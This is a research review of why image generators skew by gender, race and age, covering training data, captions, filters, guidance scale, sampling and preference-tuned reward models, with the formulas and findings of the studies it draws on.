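Image generators learn from captioned pictures, many of them from the web, so a generator can show a smaller share of female engineers than the workforce has because its training pictures did. To explain a skew, researchers have to look at who appears in the training pictures, how the captions describe them, which pictures the developer filters out, and how the program samples from the trained network.

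### Who appears in web image collections

Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had three crowdworkers label each of 35,347 people in Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned web images. Men made up 63.6% and women 35.1%. White people made up 62.5%, and no other group exceeded 10%. About 80% had lighter skin (the first three Fitzpatrick types) and 16% had darker skin.

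The early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from subsets of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned web pictures. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label nearly 200 million people in a smaller collection from the same series. The software labeled about 42% as men and 35% as women, and the rest were unclear or in crops that showed both. It labeled about 28% as white, four times as many as it labeled Black, the next largest group. It assigned no race to more than half, so white people were over 55% of those with a race label.

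Collections like these would lead a generator to favour white people and, more mildly, men. They don't obviously lead to the strongest defaults, such as the 96% white share that Balestri found in two commercial generators. They also don't seem to explain why some models mostly draw women when the prompt is only "a person".

The female skew may arise partly because men and women appear in different kinds of pictures. In Conceptual Captions, 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men were posing, while 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men were doing sports. Given the overall gender shares, women therefore made up about 53% of the people posing and 9% of those doing sports. A model trained on such a collection could draw mostly women for a prompt that suggests a posed portrait, even though men are the clear majority in the data.

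The people in web pictures are also fairly young. In a subset of 3,336 pictures in which everyone was in the same age group, 40% showed people aged 15 to 29, 45% people aged 30 to 64, and about 4% people aged 65 or over. The subset excludes grandparents pictured with grandchildren, so the true share of older people may be higher. Balestri cites a 2024 study by Gleason and colleagues in which general image searches for people returned mostly younger people with light skin.

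But the eight open models that Wei and colleagues tested drew people who looked 60 or older only 0.5% of the time. If those models learned from collections like this one, something other than the number of older people in the data must have made older people even rarer in the images. Preference tuning and sampling are possible causes.

Girrbach and colleagues also tested how well the data predict a model's gender skew. For words that describe people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they measured the share of women in LAION-400M pictures whose captions used each word. They then generated 100 pictures per word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 and measured the share of women in those. The correlation between the two shares was 0.80, so a linear fit explained about 64% of the variation between words. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions accompanied pictures of people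 who weren't white.

The 64% measures how well the data predict which words lean female and which lean male, not how much of the total skew the data caused. If a model drew 15% fewer women than appear in the data for every word, the correlation would be just as strong. The study also used LAION-400M as a stand-in for the images these models were trained on.

### Captions that mention gender or race when it seems unusual

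Caption writers are more likely to mention someone's gender when it is unexpected. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that captions in Stable Diffusion's training data stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Across 62 occupations, captions used female words more often when the pictures showed fewer women, with a correlation of −0.46.

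This habit makes the images with plain captions more skewed than the collection as a whole. Suppose 20 of every 100 mechanics in the data are women. If captions state the gender of 68% of the women and 30% of the men, about 6 women and 56 men remain whose captions just say "mechanic". Women are then about 10% of the people with plain captions, half their share in the full set. A model that accurately learns which images go with the word "mechanic" alone will draw women about 10% of the time.

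Linguists call a plain term such as "nurse" unmarked and a term with an added qualifier, such as "male nurse", marked. Race can work the same way. If captions say "a Black woman" but just "a woman" when she is white, the word "woman" becomes associated with white faces. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people describing pictures usually left out light skin but mentioned dark skin.

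The best-known evidence that models learn this pattern comes from Wolfe and Caliskan's (2022) study of CLIP. CLIP scores how well a picture fits a sentence by converting both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measuring how close they are. According to Balestri, the study found that CLIP scored the label "person" above labels that stated race or gender for white and male faces, and below them for others.

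*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeats this kind of test on three sets of faces. For each face with embedding $i_j$, the test compares a plain sentence $t_n$, "a photo of a person", with a marked one $t_m$, such as "a photo of a white person". The score is the share of the $N$ faces that lie closer to the plain sentence:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\cos(i_j, t_n) > \cos(i_j, t_m)\right].$$

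CLIP rated the plain sentence the better match for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces in the three sets. The shares for other groups were much lower in at least two of the sets. The result is best read as a difference between groups, because CLIP was more likely to favor leaving out "white" than "Black" or "Asian" but didn't always do so.

Wolfe and Caliskan also studied a CLIP-guided image generator. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that when the prompt was "an American person", the skin of the person in the picture grew lighter step by step. This comes closer to showing that the association can change a picture, although the word "American" in the prompt may have had its own effect.

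The early versions of Stable Diffusion process prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so CLIP's associations could directly affect the images they generate. The size of this effect is unknown. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate it from the effect of the image data because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. None of these studies tested whether the default changes when a second model is trained on a large collection with rewritten captions, for instance with "white" added wherever it applies.

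### What content filters remove

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how removing sexual and violent pictures from the training data changed who appeared in generated images. OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first generated more men than women, and the second generated almost only men.

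OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggested that the web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters themselves may have been biased. It had set the filters to catch nearly everything forbidden, even though this meant many false alarms. They removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

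If captions had mentioned women and men equally often before filtering, women would have made up about 48% of the mentions afterwards. That two-point shift seems too small to turn a male majority among pictured chief executives into nearly all men. The filters may have removed a larger share of women from business pictures than from the data overall, or the sampling method may have magnified a small change. OpenAI did not report how many pictures of chief executives it made, so the size of the effect is uncertain too.

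To correct for the filters, OpenAI gave more weight to the kinds of pictures they had thinned out. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting every dog picture twice during training restores the balance. For real data, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and used the ratio as the weight:

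$$\text{weight}(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}.$$

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" both came within 1% of their original values. After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had noticed a bias. But the method can only restore the original mix, and the unfiltered model already drew mostly male chief executives.

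Partly for this reason, OpenAI used looser filters for DALL·E 3 than for DALL·E 2. It is unclear whether this change contributed to the mostly female pictures in the alpha trial, since DALL·E 2 had similar biases despite its stricter filters and OpenAI published no comparison of DALL·E 3 with and without the change.

Filters that check finished pictures probably matter less for ordinary prompts. Garcia and colleagues used 4,614 captions from Conceptual Captions as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the model's safety checker flagged 36 of the pictures. Women appeared in 35% of the original pictures but accounted for 52% of the flagged ones. With so few flagged, chance could explain much of that difference. Even if all 36 had shown women, blocking them would have changed the overall gender split by less than one percentage point.

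### How guidance narrows the mix

Most diffusion models use a technique called classifier-free guidance to make pictures fit the prompt more closely. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The program then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\left[\epsilon(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right].$$

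The number $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 1$, the result is simply the prediction with the prompt. Higher values push the picture towards whatever distinguishes pictures with this caption from pictures in general. In theory, the program then samples approximately from

$$p_w(z \mid c) \propto p(z)\,p(c \mid z)^w,$$

as Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Pictures that fit the prompt very well become much more common, and less typical ones become rare. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes this loss of variety as the price of sharper pictures that match the prompt better.

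A simplified case shows what this can do to gender. Suppose the person's gender is the only thing that affects how well a picture fits the prompt. Let $O_c$ be the odds of a woman at $w = 1$ and $O_\varnothing$ the odds with an empty prompt. The odds at scale $w$ are then

$$O_w = O_\varnothing \left(\frac{O_c}{O_\varnothing}\right)^{w}.$$

If an empty prompt gives equal numbers of men and women and "a doctor" gives 70% men, a guidance scale of 3 raises the share of men to 93%. At 7.5, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reaches 99.8%. Guidance can therefore turn a moderate majority in the data into near-uniform output without any further bias in the network.

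Real models change less than this because many other features affect how well a picture fits the prompt, and sampling is approximate. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by varying only the guidance scale. They generated portraits for 33 occupations at five scales with each of three models. With the 9-billion-parameter base version of FLUX.2 [klein], the share of women in an occupation differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the scale that produced the most women and the one that produced the fewest. The corresponding range for race in Stable Diffusion 3 was 20.2 points.

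Most of FLUX.2's skew must still come from the trained network rather than from guidance. At the most lopsided guidance scale for each occupation, the gender split was 44.3 points away from even on average. Subtracting the full 15.9 points for guidance leaves an average gap of at least 28 points, or a split of about 78 to 22 or worse, even at the most balanced scale.

Kim and colleagues also found that guidance strength can explain why generators exaggerate male majorities in the workforce more often than female ones, a pattern that Girrbach and colleagues reported in their earlier study of five open models. Kim and colleagues tested 25 occupations with four wordings each. With FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority in 96% of the male-majority cases but only 40% of the female-majority ones. For Stable Diffusion 3, the difference was much smaller, 75% against 71%.

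They traced this to the empty prompt, which seems to produce mostly women. The formula above shows why that would favour men. Suppose that, without guidance, an empty prompt gives 60% women and "a therapist" gives 55%. Guidance amplifies this difference, so the share of women for "a therapist" falls to 45% at a scale of 3 and 24% at 7.5.

The researchers then shifted the empty prompt's representation towards "male". Before the change, guidance tended to reduce the share of women in any occupation where it started below about 61% with Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% with FLUX.2. Afterwards, these thresholds fell to 52% and 50%, and the difference between male and female amplification shrank. Because the researchers changed only this input, the result is good evidence that the empty prompt contributes to the imbalance.

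Other sampling settings also affect the skew. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept a trained model fixed and varied how it sampled. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of denoising steps increased, which cut the share of women from about one in 20 to one in 77. The share of men kept rising after a score for picture quality had levelled off.

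Roos and colleagues suspect that taking fewer, larger steps introduces errors that divert some images from the most common path. If so, sampling with many steps more closely reflects what the network learned, and the greater variety with few steps is a side effect of those errors. They did not test this explanation directly.

These results also make audits harder to interpret, because a test at the default settings measures only one of many possible mixes. Rahman and colleagues propose reporting the largest skew across a range of guidance scales. By their formula, an audit of five scales with 100 pictures each would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. They therefore train a small model to predict the mix at each scale without generating every picture.

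### Whether models amplify the skew in their data

Some researchers who say image generators amplify bias are comparing the images with workforce statistics. Roos and colleagues want to reserve "amplify" for output that is more skewed than the training data.

Seshadri and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training data are public. For each of 62 occupations, they made 500 pictures with each of four short prompts. They compared these with 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ is the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

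$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|.$$

A positive result means that the generated pictures are further from an even split. Version 1.4 at first seemed to amplify the skew by 12.6 points on average, but many of the captions were quite unlike the prompts. More than half stated a gender, and others described clothes or activities that hinted at one. Some used the job title differently. Captions with "president" included presidents of companies and sports organisations, while the model usually drew a head of state.

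The gap shrank as the researchers made the comparison fairer:

| What they compared | Amplification |
|---|---|
| Short prompts with all captions naming the occupation | 12.6 points |
| Short prompts with captions that had no gender words | 8.7 points |
| Short prompts with the most similarly worded captions | 6.8 points |
| Short prompts with similar captions that had no gender words | 4.4 points |
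| Pictures made from the training captions themselves | 0.7 points |
| The same, only for captions without gender words | 2.1 points |

Their engineer example shows the effect of caption wording most clearly. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those the model generated. Women were also 10% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions didn't mention gender, so the model had matched the part of its data that most resembled the prompt.

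This is a strong argument against accepting the first figure without qualification, but some amplification remains. With similar captions and no gender words, the gap was only 1.1 points for prompts that asked for "A photo of the face of" someone in an occupation, but 8.7 points for "A portrait photo of" someone in the same occupation. The last row of the table is also a fairer test than the row above it, because a model is unlikely to get the gender wrong when the prompt states it.

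The match between captions and pictures could also hide an effect of guidance, because the researchers pooled the pictures from all the captions for an occupation. Suppose half the captions for "lawyer" lean 70% male and the other half lean 70% female. If guidance made every caption produce only the gender it leans toward, the pooled pictures would still be half men and half women, and the measured amplification would be zero. But a user who typed a single short prompt would see only one gender.

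Friedrich and colleagues (2023) had compared the same kind of data and model and concluded that the model did amplify bias. Seshadri and colleagues point out that Friedrich's team chose training pictures by how well each picture matched the prompt and ignored the captions. Selecting by caption isn't neutral either, because captions chosen for their similarity to a prompt may bring in the biases of the software that measures similarity.

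Roos and colleagues give the most direct reply. They accept much of the argument about captions but object to treating amplification as a fixed property of a model. They trained small models on collections with a known skew, including a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The same network produced pictures that were less skewed than the data with weak guidance and few steps, but more skewed with strong guidance. Labels and prompts matched exactly in this test, so differences in caption wording can't explain the result.

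The two findings are compatible. For early Stable Diffusion, most of the apparent amplification in occupations seems to come from comparing short prompts with detailed captions. Guidance can add real amplification, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it adds a good deal in FLUX.2. Users write short prompts and get skewed pictures either way. The distinction matters to developers because rewriting training captions would address the mismatch between prompts and captions but not the effect of guidance.

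### Which causes researchers have tested by experiment

The evidence is strongest for guidance, because anyone with an open model can change the guidance scale and keep everything else the same. OpenAI's two GLIDE models also provide a proper experiment on filters, but they are a single pair with few published numbers.

For large generators, the evidence that the makeup of the training data causes these skews is mostly correlational. Roos and colleagues' small models reproduced the skews that the researchers had built into the data, which shows that data can cause a skew. But retraining a large generator on rebalanced data is expensive, and none of these studies did it. The evidence on captions also comes from comparisons, because Seshadri and colleagues changed which captions they counted and which prompts they used, but not the captions the model learned from.

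Outsiders can't make even the correlational comparison for commercial generators. OpenAI did not say who appears in the pictures that DALL·E 3 learned from. Balestri treats the OpenAI and Google models as black boxes for this reason. The guidance experiments tested only diffusion models and closely related designs, so their results may not apply to the autoregressive design that OpenAI switched to in 2025.

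## Experiments on preference tuning and reward models

Preference tuning may help explain why people over 60 are even rarer in generated pictures than in collections of web pictures. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, checked the documentation of the 18 open-weight models on a popular leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had gone through preference tuning, three had not, and the documentation was unclear about the other five.

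Tuning takes much less compute than pre-training, so researchers can compare who appears in the same generator's images before and after tuning, or when it is tuned with different reward models.

### From choices between pictures to a tuned generator

A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of pictures, gives each picture $x$ a score $r(x, c)$ for the prompt $c$. The standard approach, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the chance of someone picking picture A over picture B depends only on the difference between their scores:

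$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If two pictures have equal scores, people should pick each half the time. If one scores 0.5 higher, they should pick it about 62% of the time.

Next, developers tune the generator to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. If $\pi_0$ is the original generator and $\pi$ the tuned one, the goal is to maximise

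$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x, c)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (here with natural logarithms) and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible solution. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, gives $\log \pi(x) = \log \pi_0(x) + r(x)/\beta + \text{constant}$, and therefore

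$$\pi^*(x \mid c) = \frac{\pi_0(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x, c)/\beta}}{Z(c)}.$$

The formula multiplies each picture's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(c)$ to make the results add up to 1. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that research on tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

Suppose 60% of the pictures for "a person" show people from one group, and those pictures score 0.5 higher than the rest. With $\beta = 0.25$, tuning multiplies the group's odds by $e^{0.5/0.25} = e^2 \approx 7.39$, so its share becomes

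$$\frac{0.6 \times 7.39}{0.6 \times 7.39 + 0.4} \approx 0.92.$$

A group that started with a modest majority and was preferred in 62% of single comparisons now has a 92% share. This can happen without anyone asking for that group. The raters only chose between pairs of pictures, and they may have preferred the pictures of that group for their better lighting or fewer distorted hands.

The group's share depends strongly on the penalty strength, $\beta$. It would rise only to 71% with $\beta = 1$ but would exceed 99% with $\beta = 0.1$. Tuning can also reverse a majority. If the same group scored 0.5 lower than the rest, its share would fall from 60% to 17% with $\beta = 0.25$. If all groups scored equally, the share would stay at 60%, so a neutral reward model preserves the generator's existing skew.

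This objective doesn't reward variety, so it can't correct a skew that appears only across many pictures, as Li, Singh and Grover point out in *PopAlign* (2024).

Real tuning stops before it reaches the ideal solution, and a real network may be unable to represent that solution. For rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that such a network, tuned with a small $\beta$, can collapse towards a few kinds of output even when the ideal solution would keep many. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

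### Optimising pictures for a score

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens to the people in a picture when software raises the picture's score. They adjusted the random noise each picture starts from and left the generator's network unchanged. The software made a picture, scored it, worked out which small change to the noise would raise the score, and repeated this 100 times. They used three generators that can make a picture in one step, SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

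The experiment had to start with images of people of varied race and gender, which these generators rarely produce unprompted. The researchers therefore searched for noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "doctor" alone. They did this for 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders. They labelled each person's race and gender before and after optimisation by finding the closest match among portraits of real people who had stated their own.

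Two of the reward models, HPS (Human Preference Score) and ImageReward, learned from human rankings of generated pictures. When the software optimised for HPS, 89.2% of the people who had not looked white at the start looked white at the end, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who looked white at the start almost always still looked white at the end.

The researchers had searched for unusual starting noise, so almost any disturbance might have returned the pictures to the generator's white default. To test this, they also ran the procedure in reverse, to lower the scores. The non-white people then mostly stayed non-white, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the other people came to look Black. A drift back to the default would not explain why raising and lowering the scores had different effects.

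The labels are a weaker point because the researchers used CLIP to match faces, and HPS is also built from CLIP. Some pictures may therefore have changed in ways that affect the label more than a person's impression.

A second test, without optimisation, compared the scores of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward scored white people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt used an unflattering word such as "dishonest". When the prompt named a job, the reward models tended to score men higher in male-dominated jobs and women higher in female-dominated ones. But they also scored men higher in a substantial number of mostly female jobs, with no equivalent advantage for women in mostly male jobs. Tuning on these scores could therefore add to the male skew that several audits found for occupation prompts.

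Optimisation also changed gender. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the people who started as women ended up looking like men, and with CLIP more than 26% did. A high score and a female default therefore don't always go together, though these prompts named occupations, so the result doesn't show what would happen with "a person".

### What raters and reward models respond to in a face

Mannering and colleagues looked for a more specific preference by asking 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that every face was AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

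The researchers then compared only the two real photographs in each set, so that generator errors couldn't affect the result. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they were judging quality (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger when they were told to judge aesthetics (p = 0.028). However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

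To test whether reward models had learned the same preference, the researchers edited 100 face photographs, changing one attribute at a time. The edits covered 40 attributes, such as "young", "chubby" and "attractive", and produced 16,000 pictures. The researchers then measured how closely the reward models' scores tracked the strength of each edit. The table includes two control models that, according to the paper, were not trained on human preference data.

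| Model | Learned from human preferences | Attribute most closely linked to the score | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Yes | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Yes | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Yes | Narrow eyes (lower score) | 0.30 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | No | Blond hair | Not in top five |
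| CLIP | No | Heavy make-up (lower score) | Not in top five |

Several of the preference models began as CLIP and were later trained on human choices, so their link with attractiveness probably came from that later training. ImageReward's annotators were instructed to judge fidelity, harmlessness and fit with the prompt. That model's link with attractiveness is weaker, which is consistent with the effect of wording in the ranking study.

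An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also make it younger or add make-up, so these correlations don't isolate attractiveness. In real photographs, which avoid the editing problem, HPSv3's score had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in each of two datasets. The link is clear but accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores.

The researchers also tuned two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a small face generator with PickScore. Over three rounds of training, the faces from both became more attractive, according to software that predicts attractiveness, and noticeably younger and more female. For the small generator, the researchers compared 1,000 pictures made from the same random starting points before and after tuning, and found that non-white people often became white.

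Optimising the starting noise had similar effects. Mannering and colleagues optimised 300 pictures from PixArt-α for HPSv2.1, using prompts for a face, an attractive face and an unattractive face. A man became a woman in 61 of them, and a woman became a man in three. Nearly everyone whose age group changed became younger. All the faces were white from the start, so this test provides no evidence about race.

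The preference for attractive faces could override the prompt. In a larger test with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", optimisation raised the average predicted attractiveness of PixArt-α's pictures from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### From human choices to tuned video generators

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender and ethnicity through two datasets of human choices between images, reward models, and video generators tuned with those reward models. Video developers often use reward models made for still images, so the study is also relevant to image generators.

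The researchers first examined people's choices between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman doing the same activity. In HPDv2, the dataset used to train HPSv2.0, people more often chose the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, they more often chose the woman for 11 of 18. Neither count is strong evidence on its own. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

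White people appeared in 43% of the preferred pictures in HPDv2 and 40% of those in Pick-a-Pic. The paper treats this as a strong preference for white people, but they may have been just as common among the rejected pictures, because the generators probably produced many pictures of white people.

Cai and colleagues generated pictures of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, with 100 pictures per prompt. They then used reward models to score the pictures against prompts that didn't mention gender. HPSv2.0 scored men higher by 0.60 standard deviations on average, while PickScore scored women slightly higher. Both differences were in the same direction as the human choices. HPSv2.1, whose developers have not released its training data, also scored women slightly higher.

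Finally, the researchers tuned one video generator separately with each reward model. They also made two deliberately biased reward models, one that favours men and one that favours women, and tuned the generator with those.

| Reward model used for tuning | Average score of men minus women | Men in videos | White people in videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
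| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |
| Made to favour men | +1.53 | 98% | – |
| Made to favour women | −0.74 | 65% | – |

The shares in the table follow from the paper's bias scores. The figures for men come from prompts that named an ethnic group but not a gender.

In every case, the share of men moved in the direction predicted by the reward model's scores. The researchers changed the reward model and kept the starting generator the same, so this is good evidence that the choice of reward model can change who appears. The size of the change is harder to predict. HPSv2.1 scored women only slightly higher than men, yet it reduced the share of men more than the reward model made to favour women did.

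Cai and colleagues report that tuning with either version of HPS greatly reduced the over-representation of white people, but their results for race look better than they are. They measure how far each group's share departs from an equal share, and their numbers add up to 100% only if the equal share depends on how many groups appeared. Four groups appeared before tuning, making an equal share 25%, but only two appeared afterwards, making it 50%. The white share itself hardly changed with HPSv2.0 and rose with HPSv2.1. Black and East Asian people, who had made up about 3% of the people in the videos, did not appear after tuning with either version.

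These results don't show the strong convergence on white people that Abdel Magid and colleagues found. The reward models in Cai and colleagues' test did not rank white people highest, and HPSv2.0 scored them slightly below average. The two teams used different test pictures, and the video generator's output already included so many white people that their share had little room to rise.

Combining a reward model with others can also change the outcome. Cai and colleagues compared VideoCrafter2 with T2V-Turbo, a version that its developers tuned with HPSv2.1 and two models that score how well a video matches its text. The share of men was 88% with VideoCrafter2 and 92% with T2V-Turbo, although tuning with HPSv2.1 alone had greatly reduced the share in the controlled experiment.

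Preference tuning doesn't always increase a skew. Li and colleagues tested SDXL before and after direct preference optimisation, a method that tunes a generator on recorded choices without a separate reward model. They generated 100 pictures for each of 100 prompts that didn't specify gender or race. The distance from an equal gender split fell from 0.417 to 0.294. If they calculated this from all the pictures together, the majority gender's share fell from about 80% to 71%. The distance for race barely changed, from 0.666 to 0.642.

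### Whether attractiveness explains young and female defaults

A preference for attractive faces may partly explain why generated people look young by default. Raters favour attractive faces, most of the preference models give those faces higher scores, and tuning with two of these models made generated people look younger. PickScore's scores correlated most strongly with the attribute "attractive", followed by "young" at 0.56. This preference would also help explain why Alvero and colleagues found generated faces more attractive than photographs of real people.

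But a generator can favour young people without preference tuning. Mannering and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as one of three untuned models on the leaderboard. In Wei and colleagues' audit, 97% of the people drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a smaller model from the same family, looked under 40, compared with 82% for Qwen-Image, which was preference-tuned. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't measure the effect of tuning, but it is evidence that tuning isn't the main cause of every skew towards youth.

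The case is weaker for the female default. HPSv2.1 and PickScore shifted generators towards women in two separate studies, which is fairly strong evidence that those two reward models favour women. But HPSv2.0 shifted a generator towards men, and Qwen-Image drew only 13% women despite its preference tuning. A preference for attractive faces doesn't have to produce a female default. If a generator starts with mostly men, and attractive men and women both score well, tuning can give it a default of attractive young men.

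Attractiveness alone also does not seem to explain the white default. ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness of the five preference models, yet optimising for it made 76% of non-white people look white.

Attractiveness ratings are also not independent of age and gender. Mannering and colleagues used software trained on people's ratings of photographs. If those people rated young women highest, the software will count youth and femininity as part of attractiveness. Explaining a young, female default by attractiveness would then be partly circular.

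A better test would tune the same generator twice, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a version that no longer rewards attractiveness. Both runs would need the same prompts, random starting points and value of $\beta$. If rewarding attractiveness causes the shift, the second generator should keep its original mix of ages and genders. If it still produces more young women, the reward model must score them higher for other reasons. Researchers would need to rate attractiveness relative to people of the same age and gender, because otherwise removing the reward for attractiveness would also remove much of the preference for youth.

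They could also ask raters to choose between images of an attractive 65-year-old and a plain 25-year-old, matched for lighting and sharpness. None of the three studies ran either test.

### From public reward models to commercial generators

Commercial developers don't disclose their reward data, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the reward models that shape ChatGPT's or Gemini's images. Public reward models are a poor guide to the direction of skew in commercial ones, since even two versions of the same model, HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1, shifted the gender balance of the same video generator's output in opposite directions. A company's own raters, instructions and prompts could easily matter as much as the difference between those versions.

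The strongest results on race also come from optimising individual pictures rather than from training. Optimisation at generation time changes one picture over many steps to raise its score. Training changes the network for all prompts at once, and developers can stop early or use a larger penalty. A product that makes several pictures and shows the highest-scoring one would apply milder selection, since it can choose only among the people already in those pictures.

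Competition on leaderboards could still push commercial generators towards attractive faces. People compare pictures from two models, and their choices determine the models' ratings. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a contest with the rankings from their own study. Attractive generated faces beat less attractive real photographs by about 124 rating points, equivalent to winning about two thirds of comparisons. More attractive photographs beat less attractive generated faces by only about 12 points. The researchers chose these match-ups to show a weakness, so the numbers don't measure how distorted any actual leaderboard is.

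### Reward models built for balance

The simplest repair is to correct the score. Mannering and colleagues add a term to each reward score that depends on the face's predicted attractiveness $A$:

$$\hat{S} = S + b_0 A + b_1.$$

They chose $b_0$ and $b_1$ to keep the new score close to the old one while having it carry as little information as possible about attractiveness. For each of five generators, they set these values with 1,000 pictures and tested them on 9,000 others. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 and HPSv3, the correlation between attractiveness and the score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not tune a generator with the corrected scores, so the effect on who appears in its images is unknown.

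Removing a preference from the reward would not remove a skew that the generator already has. Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model because they argued that it would reinforce the male majority in their video generator, although the formula for the ideal solution implies that it would leave the majority unchanged. Their reward model that favours women reduced the share of men from 90% to 65%.

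A fixed advantage for women doesn't suit every prompt. With $\beta = 0.25$, women would need to score about 0.55 higher to turn a 90% male majority into an even split. For a prompt such as "a nurse", where men might already be only 10% of the people, the same advantage would reduce them to about 1%.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing sets of pictures. Their method, PopAlign, labels a varied set as preferred and the generator's default set as rejected. SDXL drew only six women in 100 pictures of doctors and none in 100 pictures of engineers, so the researchers could not get varied sets by rerunning the plain prompt. They added words such as "Asian male" or "female" to the prompts, then trained the generator to produce similar pictures from the plain prompt.

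PopAlign reduced SDXL's distance from equal shares from 0.417 to 0.184 for gender and from 0.666 to 0.258 for race. It also reduced both distances in the version of SDXL that had already gone through preference tuning. Some skew remained in both versions, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't remove it all.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, built the count directly into the reward. Their method, Fair-GRPO, generates a batch of $N$ pictures for a prompt and uses classifiers to count how many people fall into each group. A picture of someone from group $k$, which has $N_k$ members in the batch, gets a reward of roughly

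$$\log \frac{N - N_k}{N_k}.$$

In a batch with 15 men and five women, each picture of a woman gets a reward of about +1.1 and each picture of a man gets about −1.1. With ten of each, both get 0. For attributes with more than two groups, the researchers subtract the average so that the reward is also 0 when the groups are equal. They add up the rewards for gender, age and race, and keep a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. The reward changes with each prompt and weakens as the mix becomes more even.

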